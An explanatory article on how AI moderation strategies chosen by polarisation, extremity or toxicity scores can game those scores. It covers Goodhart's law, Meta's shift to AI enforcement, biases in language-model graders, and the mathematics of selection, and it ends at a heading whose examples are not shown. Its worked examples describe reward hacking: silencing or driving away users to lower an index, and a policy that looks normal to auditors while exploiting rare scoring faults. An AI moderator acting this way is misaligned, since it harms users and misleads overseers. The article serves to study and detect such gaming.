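# How AI content moderation can game polarisation and extremity scores, and how to detect it

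## How AI moderation strategies come to be chosen by a score

Online platforms moderate content by deciding which posts stay up, how many people see them and who keeps an account. For most of the history of social media, paid reviewers made the difficult decisions, while software dealt with spam and copies of known illegal material. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now read a post in context and apply a written policy to it, and platforms have begun to use them for the reviewers' work. Researchers have also let AI systems choose between strategies for moderating a discussion, usually by how far each strategy moves a number computed from that discussion. The number may be a polarisation index, which summarises the spread of a population's opinions, or an extremity score, which is the average distance of posts or users from a point labelled neutral.

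A polarisation or extremity score can improve while the discussion stays the same or gets worse. How that happens depends on what a moderator can do and how the score comes to determine what the moderator does.

### Actions, decisions and strategies

A human or AI moderator can respond to a post with a warning, demotion, removal, a ban or a reply. To warn, the moderator tells the user that the post breaks a rule, or attaches a notice for other readers. Demotion leaves the post online but ranks it lower in people's feeds, so fewer people see it. Users who suspect that their posts have been demoted without notice call this a shadow ban. Removal takes the post down, and a ban closes the account temporarily or permanently. The moderator can also leave everything in place and reply in the thread to correct a claim or calm a quarrel. Language models have made it practical to reply to thousands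 of people individually, which it wasn't before.

A moderation decision applies one action to one post or user. A moderation strategy is the rule or trained policy that produces such decisions over time. A simple strategy might demote every post that a classifier rates as more than 80% likely to be abusive, warn the author on the second occasion and ban them on the fifth. An experienced reviewer can read a removed post and judge whether the removal followed the rules. Nobody can check a whole strategy this way, because it acts on millions of posts and users react to it by leaving, softening their wording or taking the quarrel elsewhere. Two strategies that agree on nearly every post may produce quite different communities after half a year. Anyone who wants to compare them has to summarise all these effects in a number.

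### Score and outcome

That number is the score, or proxy, written M(s) for a strategy s. G(s) is the outcome that the score is meant to stand for, such as less hostility between groups or less harm to users. Higher is better for both, so a polarisation index, which a platform wants to lower, enters M with a minus sign. Selection by a score means choosing the strategy with the highest M(s) and hoping that its G(s) is high too.

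Selecting on G directly would be better, but hardly anyone does, because outcomes are slow to change and expensive to measure. Hostility between political groups shifts over months, if at all, while an engineering team choosing between two thresholds wants an answer within the week. Measuring what people think of the other side means recruiting a panel, surveying it repeatedly and keeping participants from dropping out, whereas a language model can grade a day's posts for hostility at trivial cost.

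People disagree even about single posts, and one reader may see abuse where another sees fair criticism. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that companies reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions about users' content or accounts in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. If platforms so often reverse individual decisions, they can hardly expect agreement on whether a whole community has become healthier.

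### Four routes from a score to a strategy

The simplest method is a live experiment. The platform randomly assigns users to variants of a strategy, such as five wordings of a warning, waits a week or two and keeps the variant with the best average score. Because assignment is random, any difference in M between the groups must come from the variants or from chance. But random assignment does not close the gap between M and G. Even a faultless experiment can show that the third wording lowers measured toxicity without showing whether anybody became less hostile.

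In reinforcement learning, the system finds its strategy by trial and error. At each step t it observes the state of the discussion, takes an action and receives a reward r(t), and the training procedure then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. Suppose the designers set the reward equal to the fall in a polarisation index P since the previous step:

r(t) = P(t−1) − P(t)

Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to P(0) − P(T), which depends only on the index's starting and final values. A policy that persuaded people would therefore receive the same total reward as one that drove half of them away, if the index fell by the same amount.

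Developers can also use simulated platforms to search for strategies. They fill an artificial network with simple mathematical agents, or with language models playing users, and run each candidate strategy on it. They then discard the poor scorers, vary the good ones and run the simulation again. Much of the appeal is that bad candidates don't harm real users. Simulated runs can also be far quicker than live ones, so a search may test thousands of candidates where a live experiment compares five. However, errors in either the simulator or the score can affect which strategy wins.

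The last route is easy to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to set out to optimise a score. A system logs its past actions and the scores that followed, then imitates the actions that scored well, using them as examples in a language model's instructions or as data for the next round of training. After a few rounds, everything in its repertoire has been filtered by score. Imitating past decisions without this filtering doesn't select for a score. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and this passes on the reviewers' habits, good and bad. It would become selection by a score if someone first filtered the decisions by how well they had scored.

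These routes differ in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the score determines which strategy survives. A rough measure of this pressure is the number of candidates compared or training steps taken. Choosing the better of two warnings applies very little pressure, while a million steps of reinforcement learning can apply a great deal. More pressure makes it more likely that the winning strategy has gamed the score, meaning that it raised M in a way that does nothing for G. Gaming does not require intention, so a demotion threshold that an engineer picked from a list of fifty can game a score as thoroughly as any learning system.

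The general warning is older than social media. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote of British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was referring to the relations between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, which officials had hoped to use to guide policy and which broke down in the early 1970s. The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because a score may remain useful under light pressure. Later writers have also distinguished several mechanisms that Strathern's sentence covers.

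### How far platforms have automated moderation by late 2026

Between April and June 2026 TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos, and its automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the removals, the largest share the company has recorded, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which carries TikTok's own release. The percentage exaggerates how much judgement has passed to machines. TikTok's systems remove a video by themselves only when they are highly confident, as The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026) explains, and the company sends bullying, misinformation and anything that depends on local culture to people. The software can mistake a bottle of kombucha for alcohol, for example. Easy cases therefore raise the automated share. Even so, TikTok restored 8.8 million of the videos it had removed in the first quarter of the year, or about 5%.

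A figure for the whole European Union is lower and harder to interpret. The Digital Services Act obliges platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. In early September 2026 the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion such statements over six months, from 367 platforms, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. But Maynard points out in a blog analysis of the database that one service, Google Shopping, files the large majority of statements, and nearly all of them concern product listings. The 43% is therefore almost no evidence of how platforms handle political argument.

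In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asked platforms to treat automated moderation as a temporary measure for the pandemic. In 2026 the group acknowledged that automation would remain, in a piece titled *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture, which had supplied it with human moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). People would still write the rules and make the most serious decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts. Language models have already replaced about half of all requests for human review, and Meta wants them to handle 90% of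 moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will compare each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and will switch to AI-first enforcement only once the technology has consistently beaten the existing systems in all of its tests. Meta therefore uses test scores to choose which model enforces its rules. It stresses that the rules themselves are not changing, but a new model will apply the same words differently, so the moderation strategy changes with the model. The scores in Meta's announcements count violations and mistakes, not polarisation, but choosing a model by its polarisation score would work the same way and be just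 as exposed to error.

In early results on adult sexual solicitation, the AI systems caught twice as much violating content as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of impostors posing as the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, though that figure depends on users' readiness to report impostors as well as on how many there are. The Oversight Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the systems could bring significant benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, if they met their goals, but that the approach also carried some risk.

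Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users who appealed often reached only more AI. On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published the testimony of Meta employees, who spoke anonymously. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their claims that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay, while "skeleton teams" of remaining staff struggle to correct the mistakes. Summaries differ on the size of the staff cuts. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams are at two-thirds or half of their former size, while Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) gives a half or a third. Infobae also reports the employees' view that each fault reaches more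 users because a machine acts so much faster than a person.

Meta told the Guardian in reply that in its latest tests, the AI systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more actual violations. The Decoder's summary shows that Meta had cited the same two percentages to the Financial Times earlier in the year. The later tests may have happened to agree with the earlier ones, but outsiders cannot tell, because Meta has not published the method, the definition of a mistake or the languages covered, and nobody independent has verified the result.

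The 13% is itself a score, and its meaning depends on how Meta built it. If the company's experienced reviewers supplied the right answers, a "mistake" means a disagreement with them, and the result won't reveal their blind spots. An overall figure can also hide differences between languages. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in a test, 90 on English posts and 10 on posts in other languages. An AI system that cuts the English mistakes by a fifth, to 72, and raises the others by half, to 15, makes 87 in all. That is 13% fewer, but speakers of the other languages are considerably worse off. These numbers are invented, but they show that Meta's figure and its employees' complaint could both be true.

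The employees' evidence is limited because they deal with errors all day and don't know how often errors occur overall. Outside counts are inconclusive too. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, but Infobae cautions that such records don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

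Meta does publish some measures regularly, and they raise the same difficulty. One is enforcement precision, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines as the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Precision doesn't count the violations that a platform leaves up, so a company can raise it by removing only the most blatant posts. The raw count of mistakes is even easier to lower, because a platform that removes far less will naturally make fewer of them, as Social Media Today remarked of Meta's 2025 figures.

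The other regular measure is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. When prevalence rose in several categories in the third quarter of 2025, Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewer training that had altered how reviewers labelled the samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta added that AI would also help measure prevalence from then on, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next enforcement report, it credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. If the new measurement method was in place by then, AI systems helped both to remove the content and to estimate how much remained, and any kind of violating post that both systems failed to recognise would have stayed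 on the platform without being counted.

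## What polarisation and extremity scores measure and what they miss

Meta's published measures count posts that break its rules, but people can be bitterly divided without breaking any. Researchers therefore use other scores to measure polarisation in a discussion, based on the wording of posts, users' estimated opinions, the ties between users or surveys. These scores measure different things, so a strategy can improve one while another gets worse.

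### Scores from the wording of posts

A mean extremity score starts with a grader, nowadays usually a language model, that reads each post and picks a label. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCorps*, give the full instructions for theirs. EvoCorps is a team of AI agents that joins simulated discussions in order to calm them. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, places each comment on one of five levels:

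| Label | What the label covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Very Moderate | very balanced, neutral or mild views | 0 |
| Moderate | somewhat balanced or mild views | 0.25 |
| Neutral | neither moderate nor extreme | 0.5 |
| Extreme | strong, polarised or one-sided views | 0.75 |
| Very Extreme | highly polarised, radical or absolutist views | 1 |

The score is the average value of the comments multiplied by 100. Lin and colleagues count only comments by ordinary users on posts with more than 50 comments.

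On this scale, "Neutral" is the name of the third level and also part of the description of the lowest, so a comment that only gives the date of a vote could reasonably score either 0 or 50. If the grader labelled every comment Neutral, the discussion would score 50, which is higher than the 45.1 that Lin and colleagues report for their most extreme result, a simulated discussion after 30 rounds of attack by malicious accounts. So the score is not strictly a distance from neutral, although they describe extremity that way.

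The scale also doesn't record which side a comment takes, and averaging the scores hides their spread. A thread of Neutral comments scores 50, and so does a thread split evenly between Very Moderate and Very Extreme. Lin and colleagues also compute the variance of the labels, which would distinguish the two threads. While it runs, EvoCorps relies on a different rating, from 0 to 4, that gives more weight to comments with more likes. Under its instructions to the model, one extreme comment with over 50 likes can raise the rating from 1 to 3. The rating can therefore change when readers like different comments, even if nobody writes anything new.

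The same grader measures sentiment by sorting comments into five classes from Very Negative (0) to Very Positive (1). This captures tone, which is a poor guide to hostility, since a grieving comment is negative and a gloating one may be cheerful. Most toxicity scores have come from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores each text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

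### Scores from opinions

Other scores place each user on a line from −1 to +1, with 0 as the neutral point. Variance is the average squared distance of users from the group's average, so it measures how far people stand from one another. Some papers, including *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2024), add up the squared distances without dividing by the number of users. Banning a user, whatever their opinion, either lowers that total or leaves it unchanged.

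People don't always say what they think, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of opinion in networks, keeps belief and speech apart. Each person i has an internal opinion b(i). *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) likens it to the view a person would hold in a social vacuum, and it stays the same however long people talk. Each person also has an expressed opinion e(i), which friends can see. In every round, people replace their expressed opinion with an average of their own internal opinion and their friends' latest expressed opinions. With equal weights, the rule is:

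new e(i) = [b(i) + sum of friends' e] ÷ [1 + number of friends]

Repeating this brings the expressed opinions to a single resting point. Liao, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *PACIFIER*, which presents a system that learns which users to moderate, measure polarisation at that point as the mean squared expressed opinion:

index = [e(1)² + e(2)² + … + e(n)²] ÷ n

The index is 0 when everyone expresses a neutral opinion and 1 when everyone expresses an extreme one. It averages squared distances from neutral, while variance averages squared distances from the group's average opinion, so the index equals the variance plus the square of that average. The two are equal when opposing opinions average out to neutral, and the index is higher when the group as a whole leans one way.

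*Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) describes this as one of the few opinion models that researchers have validated on small and medium-sized groups. That is some support, but a platform with millions of users is a different setting. Its operators can read only what people post, so they have to guess at internal opinions.

### Four users in two pairs

Ann and Ben are friends who both hold the opinion +1, and Cara and Dev are friends who both hold −1. Neither pair has ties to the other. Everyone hears only their own view, so everyone expresses what they believe, and the index is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.

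Suppose a moderator persuades Ann, so that her internal opinion becomes 0. She now expresses the average of 0 and Ben's expressed opinion, and Ben expresses the average of 1 and hers:

Ann = (0 + Ben) ÷ 2

Ben = (1 + Ann) ÷ 2

The solution is 1/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Ben. Ann has given up the belief but still echoes her friend a little. The index falls to (1/9 + 4/9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.64.

Now suppose the moderator leaves Ann's belief at +1 but holds her public expression at 0, perhaps by letting only her blandest posts through. Ben then expresses (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1/2, and the index falls to (0 + 1/4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.56. A moderator trying to minimise the index would therefore silence Ann rather than persuade her. Variance also favours silencing, because it is lower after silencing (0.42) than after persuasion (0.58). The mean square of the internal opinions would favour persuasion,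 because it is 1 after silencing and 0.75 after persuasion, but no platform can observe internal opinions.

The result holds in connected groups of any size whose members all lean the same way. A persuaded member still repeats some of what friends say, while a silenced member repeats none of it and so moderates the friends' expressed opinions more. However, the result depends on treating silence as neutrality. If Ann's account disappears and the score averages the three remaining users, Ben goes back to expressing +1 and the index returns to 1.

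Persuasion can even raise the index. Suppose two friends hold opinions of +1 and −1. They moderate each other, so they express +1/3 and −1/3, and the index is 0.11. If the first is persuaded to hold 0 instead, she moderates her friend less, and they express −1/3 and −2/3. The index rises to 0.28, although variance falls from 0.11 to 0.03 because their expressed opinions are closer together.

### Ties between users and feelings between groups

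Network scores use the ties between users. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2023) defines a disagreement index that adds up the squared differences in expressed opinion between connected users. In the four-user example, polarisation starts at its maximum, but the index starts at 0 because nobody has a tie to an opponent. The index rises to 0.11 when the moderator persuades Ann and to 0.25 when the moderator silences her. Anyone trying to minimise the index could cut the ties between the camps.

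Modularity, a common measure of separation, is the share of ties that fall inside the camps minus the share expected by chance. For the four users it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 whatever Ann believes or says, because the ties don't change. Random-walk measures follow a hypothetical reader who moves from account to account along the ties, and compare how often that reader stays in the starting camp with how often they cross over. All these measures depend heavily on what the researcher counts as a tie. For example, two camps that never follow each other but often trade insults are separate in the follow network and well mixed in the reply network.

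Affective polarisation is dislike between political groups, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Respondents rate their own side and the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the score is the first rating minus the second, so ratings of 80 and 20 give a gap of 60. The score doesn't measure policy opinions. It can also rise without anyone disliking the other side more, as when a person's ratings move from 80 and 20 to 90 and 20. Nor does it show whether narrowing the gap makes people more attached to democratic rules.

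Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, measured something related to this dislike. They had 122 people each spend ten minutes on an artificial social network where 30 AI agents had argued about a universal basic income. Participants who saw the polarised version found the debate more emotional and group identities more prominent, and perceived less expressed uncertainty, than those who saw the moderate version. But the polarised agents were both more extreme and more confrontational, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their opinions from that of their tone.

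### Where the scores disagree

The following cases use invented populations. The figures describe expressed opinions and leave silent users out of the average.

| Case | Mean extremity from a grader | Variance | Mean squared index | Warmth gap in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users are at −1 and half at +1; all move to +1 | stays at the top | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | opinions don't settle it |
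| Camps at −0.2 and +0.2 come to hate each other | stays low | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 | rises |
| Ninety users are at ±0.2 and ten at ±1; the ten fall silent | falls | 0.14 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.04 | unchanged |
| All users are at 0; half adopt a correct view at +1 | probably rises | 0 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.5 | opinions don't settle it |

When two camps at opposite extremes converge on one of those extremes, variance drops to its minimum, just as it would if they had met in the middle, but the mean squared index doesn't change. Variance is therefore more useful to someone worried about conflict between camps, and the index is more useful to someone worried about radicalisation.

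In the second case, the opinion scores miss the hatred. A toxicity score will pick it up if people express it rudely, but will miss polite contempt because it contains no rude words. The third case is harder to detect because every score computed from posts improves, and toxicity may fall as well if the ten were abusive. Nobody's opinions or feelings have changed, but only a survey that still reaches the silent ten would show this.

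In the last case, the neutral position is factually wrong. In the 1950s, when the link between smoking and lung cancer was still publicly disputed, a person midway between accepting and denying it would have had the best possible extremity score. A comment saying that smoking causes lung cancer and that no serious evidence suggests otherwise is correct, but it is also one-sided and fits the EvoCorps description of Extreme. If the other half of the users also adopted the correct view, variance would return to 0 while the mean squared index rose to 1.

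### How reliable language models are as graders

Human annotators also disagree with one another. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average human rating than the median annotator's were, and other work in which GPT-4 was more consistent than people on political stance and sentiment. But a consistent grader can still be biased if it always errs in the same direction.

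In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) examined the direction of labelling errors by comparing three small open models' labels with existing human labels on several sets of tweets. Human labellers had marked 67.5% of the abortion tweets as opposed to abortion. Zephyr marked 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9%. All three overused the label for no stance, which made a strongly opinionated set of tweets look mild. On hate speech the models erred in opposite directions, and Mistral flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets. Zephyr's estimate of the overall share of hate speech matched the human figure of 43.0%, but only because its false alarms offset the nearly one third of hateful tweets it missed. None of the four prompts Kotte tried corrected the errors across all the models. The paper is a preprint that covers one political topic and tests only small models, so its percentages may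 not apply to the leading ones, which are far larger.

Newer models can err the other way. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had a model write an argument for a given position on a five-level scale, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". They then asked the same model, in a separate call, to identify the position from the text. Across 112 debate topics, none of the nine models recovered the original level more than 70% of the time with default settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered "Agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases but plain "Agree" in only 14.7%, and across the models, moderate positions often came back as extreme ones. The models may write moderate arguments too strongly, read them as stronger than they are, or both. A small comparison with human readers, on a single topic, suggests both. Both errors affect scores on a simulated platform, because language models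 write the users' posts and then grade them.

Kotte found a bias towards neutral, while Liu and colleagues found a bias towards the extremes, so no standard correction will fix every grader. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that several studies have found that different language models often disagree markedly about the same content. A platform's score may therefore jump simply because it switched models.

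Such errors matter for choosing a strategy if they change the result of a comparison. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this by repeating 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. They collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by finding one that didn't exist. The error rate was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. It approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where a comparison of two similar moderation strategies is likely to fall. Better models than those of 2025 should lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but a model's accuracy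 explained much less of the risk than the nature of the task did.

Lin and colleagues defend their grader by arguing that every condition used the same model and instructions, so any bias affected all conditions alike. A constant bias would cancel when one score is subtracted from another, but a moderation strategy changes how people write, and the bias may change with it. If a grader recognises extreme views more easily in angry prose than in calm prose, a strategy that only makes people calmer will appear to have moderated their views. Their check on the grader was also lenient. They compared its labels with those already in the data and counted labels up to one level apart as agreeing. By that standard, two graders choosing among the five levels at random would agree 52% of the time.

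### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API is still running in late 2026, but it will remain active only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February and won't help users move to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it came to play in research. The definition of toxicity is part of the problem. It requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic on either ground alone. It is also unclear whether toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site.

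Perspective also scored each text without its context, so a quoted insult or a slur used affectionately among friends could count as abuse. In tests on tweets by members of the US Congress, its scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every threshold. The best F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.33. Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. A multilingual platform trying to minimise average toxicity could therefore lower its score just by losing English speakers.

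Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without marking the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone who had compared a moderation strategy before and after such an update would have mistaken the effect of the update for an effect of the strategy.

Replacing Perspective won't remove these problems. Scores from OpenAI's free moderation service can shift in the same way, because developers reach it through a name that always points to the latest model. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against assuming that Perspective was worse than its rivals, because critics know its faults partly from what Jigsaw published. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare its successors with it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026)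 reports that in every language tested, fully automated moderation of hate speech, a narrower target than toxicity, would either remove large amounts of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hateful posts.

### Whether less polarisation is a proper aim

Even if a score measured polarisation perfectly, people could reasonably disagree about whether it should fall. Lin and colleagues make the usual argument for lowering it, that polarisation erodes social trust and speeds up the spread of misinformation. There is also evidence that AI can bring people closer together. The Habermas Machine collects participants' opinions on a question and uses a language model to draft group statements. A second model predicts how strongly the participants will endorse each draft, and the system picks the most promising one and revises it in response to their criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation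 with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that in trials with more than 5,700 people, over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less polarised afterwards. The statements also included dissenting views rather than only the majority's.

Zaghouani also sets out the objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people must be free to speak for themselves and to contest how others represent them. Volpe reads Habermas as never having wanted discussion to be organised around consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that whoever chooses the target, the training data and the method of combining opinions has already decided what deliberation is for. A system that searches for wording most people will endorse may find it by leaving out the conflict of values that brought them together. The trials can't settle this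 dispute because they measured endorsement, which the critics say is not enough.

The objection is strongest against variance and mean extremity, which count disagreement itself as the harm. Someone who campaigned against slavery when most respectable people tolerated it would have raised both. The objection is weaker against the warmth gap, since people can keep all their opinions and still hate each other less. It still has some force there, because a persecuted group may have good reason to feel cold towards its persecutors. Reducing hostility is easier to defend than reducing disagreement, but a moderator cannot tell which has happened from a score computed only from opinions.

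Zaghouani proposes no longer selecting statements on agreement alone. A candidate statement would gain points for covering all the main clusters of opinion and for representing minorities, and lose points for omitting important criticisms. It would also have to name at least one unresolved conflict, and participants could veto the statement. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme. Its measures of coverage and omission are also proxies, because they rely on software that estimates how similar two passages are. Somebody also has to decide how much weight each measure gets relative to endorsement, and Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for those weights before the discussion starts.

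## Why choosing strategies by an imperfect score widens its error

A score can be accurate enough to describe a discussion and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose a strategy. If a platform scores one strategy picked at random, the score may be no more likely to be too high than too low. But if it scores a thousand strategies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is much more likely to be too high, because a strategy can rank first through a good outcome, an error in its favour, or both. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error, and it can be calculated exactly for the simplest kind.

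### The best of n strategies

Let each strategy's score be its outcome plus an error:

M = G + E

The outcome G and the error E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score M is then right on average, and its correlation with the outcome is 0.71. A platform draws n strategies and keeps the one with the highest M.

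The highest of n standard normal values averages about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. M has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and multiplying these averages by √2 gives the winner's expected score. G and E have the same distribution and enter M in the same way, so for any given M, each contributes half on average. The winner's expected outcome is therefore half its expected score.

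| Strategies compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected outcome | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

A strategy picked at random has an expected outcome of 0, so selection helps in every row, and comparing more strategies helps more. But the overstatement grows just as fast as the outcome does. (Methods that separate choosing a strategy from judging it can correct for this.)

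The share of one half comes from giving G and E equal variances. If G has variance a and E has variance b, the outcome contributes a/(a + b) of the winner's score. When the errors have twice the standard deviation of the real differences between strategies, that share is one fifth, and the highest-scoring of 100 strategies has an expected score of 5.61 and an expected outcome of 1.12. Five wordings of the same warning probably differ very little in their real effects, so comparing them may be closer to this case than to the one in the table.

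Selection also makes the score less informative about the strategies that remain. Roughly one strategy in 430 scores above 4, and among these the correlation between score and outcome is only 0.27. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the outcome keeps improving even as stronger selection shrinks the correlation towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak when the outcome levels off below its maximum, and strong when it sinks to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished useless from harmful over-optimisation and proved that the difference depends on how often very large errors occur.

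### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because huge ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that one strategy in a thousand also triggers a grader fault that adds 100 points to its score, regardless of its effect on the discussion. With ten candidates, the fault hardly matters, and the winner's expected outcome is 1.08. With a hundred, it is 1.61. With a thousand, it falls to 0.97, lower than with ten, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has triggered the fault. Such a candidate always wins, but its outcome is on average no better than that of a random pick.

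In this example the outcome eventually recovers, because a very large search finds many faulty candidates, and the better ones tend to win. It does not recover if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A longer search then keeps turning up larger errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of the outcome and has a sufficiently heavier tail, stronger selection eventually returns the winner's expected outcome to the average of all strategies, no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected outcome instead grows without limit, provided that outcomes have no upper limit.

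Developers using reinforcement learning often penalise a policy for straying from its starting behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when the score's error is heavy-tailed. A policy can behave exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally take an action that is mistakenly given an enormous score. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence is close to zero. A moderation policy of this kind would look normal in almost every thread an auditor sampled.

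Selection can still fail when the error is light-tailed, if the error depends on the outcome. In another of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad strategies and noisy for middling ones, with noise that averages zero. Strong selection then nearly always picks a middling strategy whose score is too high by chance, because large errors are more common than outstanding strategies. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors belong mostly to the strategies with the worst outcomes. As selection gets stronger, the outcome falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy.

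### Trade-offs with something the score omits

Errors can also arise because a score leaves out something valuable. Suppose a moderation team has ten hours a day to divide between calming quarrels and welcoming new members. If it spends x hours on quarrels, let the outcome be √x + √(10 − x), so that both kinds of work matter and each has diminishing returns. The score counts only the work on quarrels, so it is √x. As x rises from 1 to 5, the score rises from 1 to 2.24 and the outcome from 4 to 4.47. As x rises from 5 to 10, the score rises to 3.16 but the outcome falls to 3.16, well below its starting value of 4. Anyone who checked the score only while x was below 5 would have seen it rise with the outcome.

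Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, given diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, optimising a score that depends on only some of the things that matter can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarises this result. In economics, Holmström and Milgrom had already shown in 1991 that strong incentives for one measurable task can draw a worker's effort away from other valuable tasks.

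Adding the missing good to the score with a fixed weight may not solve the problem. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and whose copies survive only if they take the action that the environment rewards. An agent that always pursues the task does best where only task completion counts, but all its copies die out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. An agent that gives both aims fixed weights avoids immediate extinction, but as the stakes of the task rise, it chooses the task almost every time, even in situations where people never reward that choice. Survival in the model is all or nothing, which is harsher than most real selection, but the problem with fixed weights doesn't depend on that, because a large enough gain in the score can outweigh any finite penalty.

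### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by what breaks the link between score and outcome. The moderation examples below are invented.

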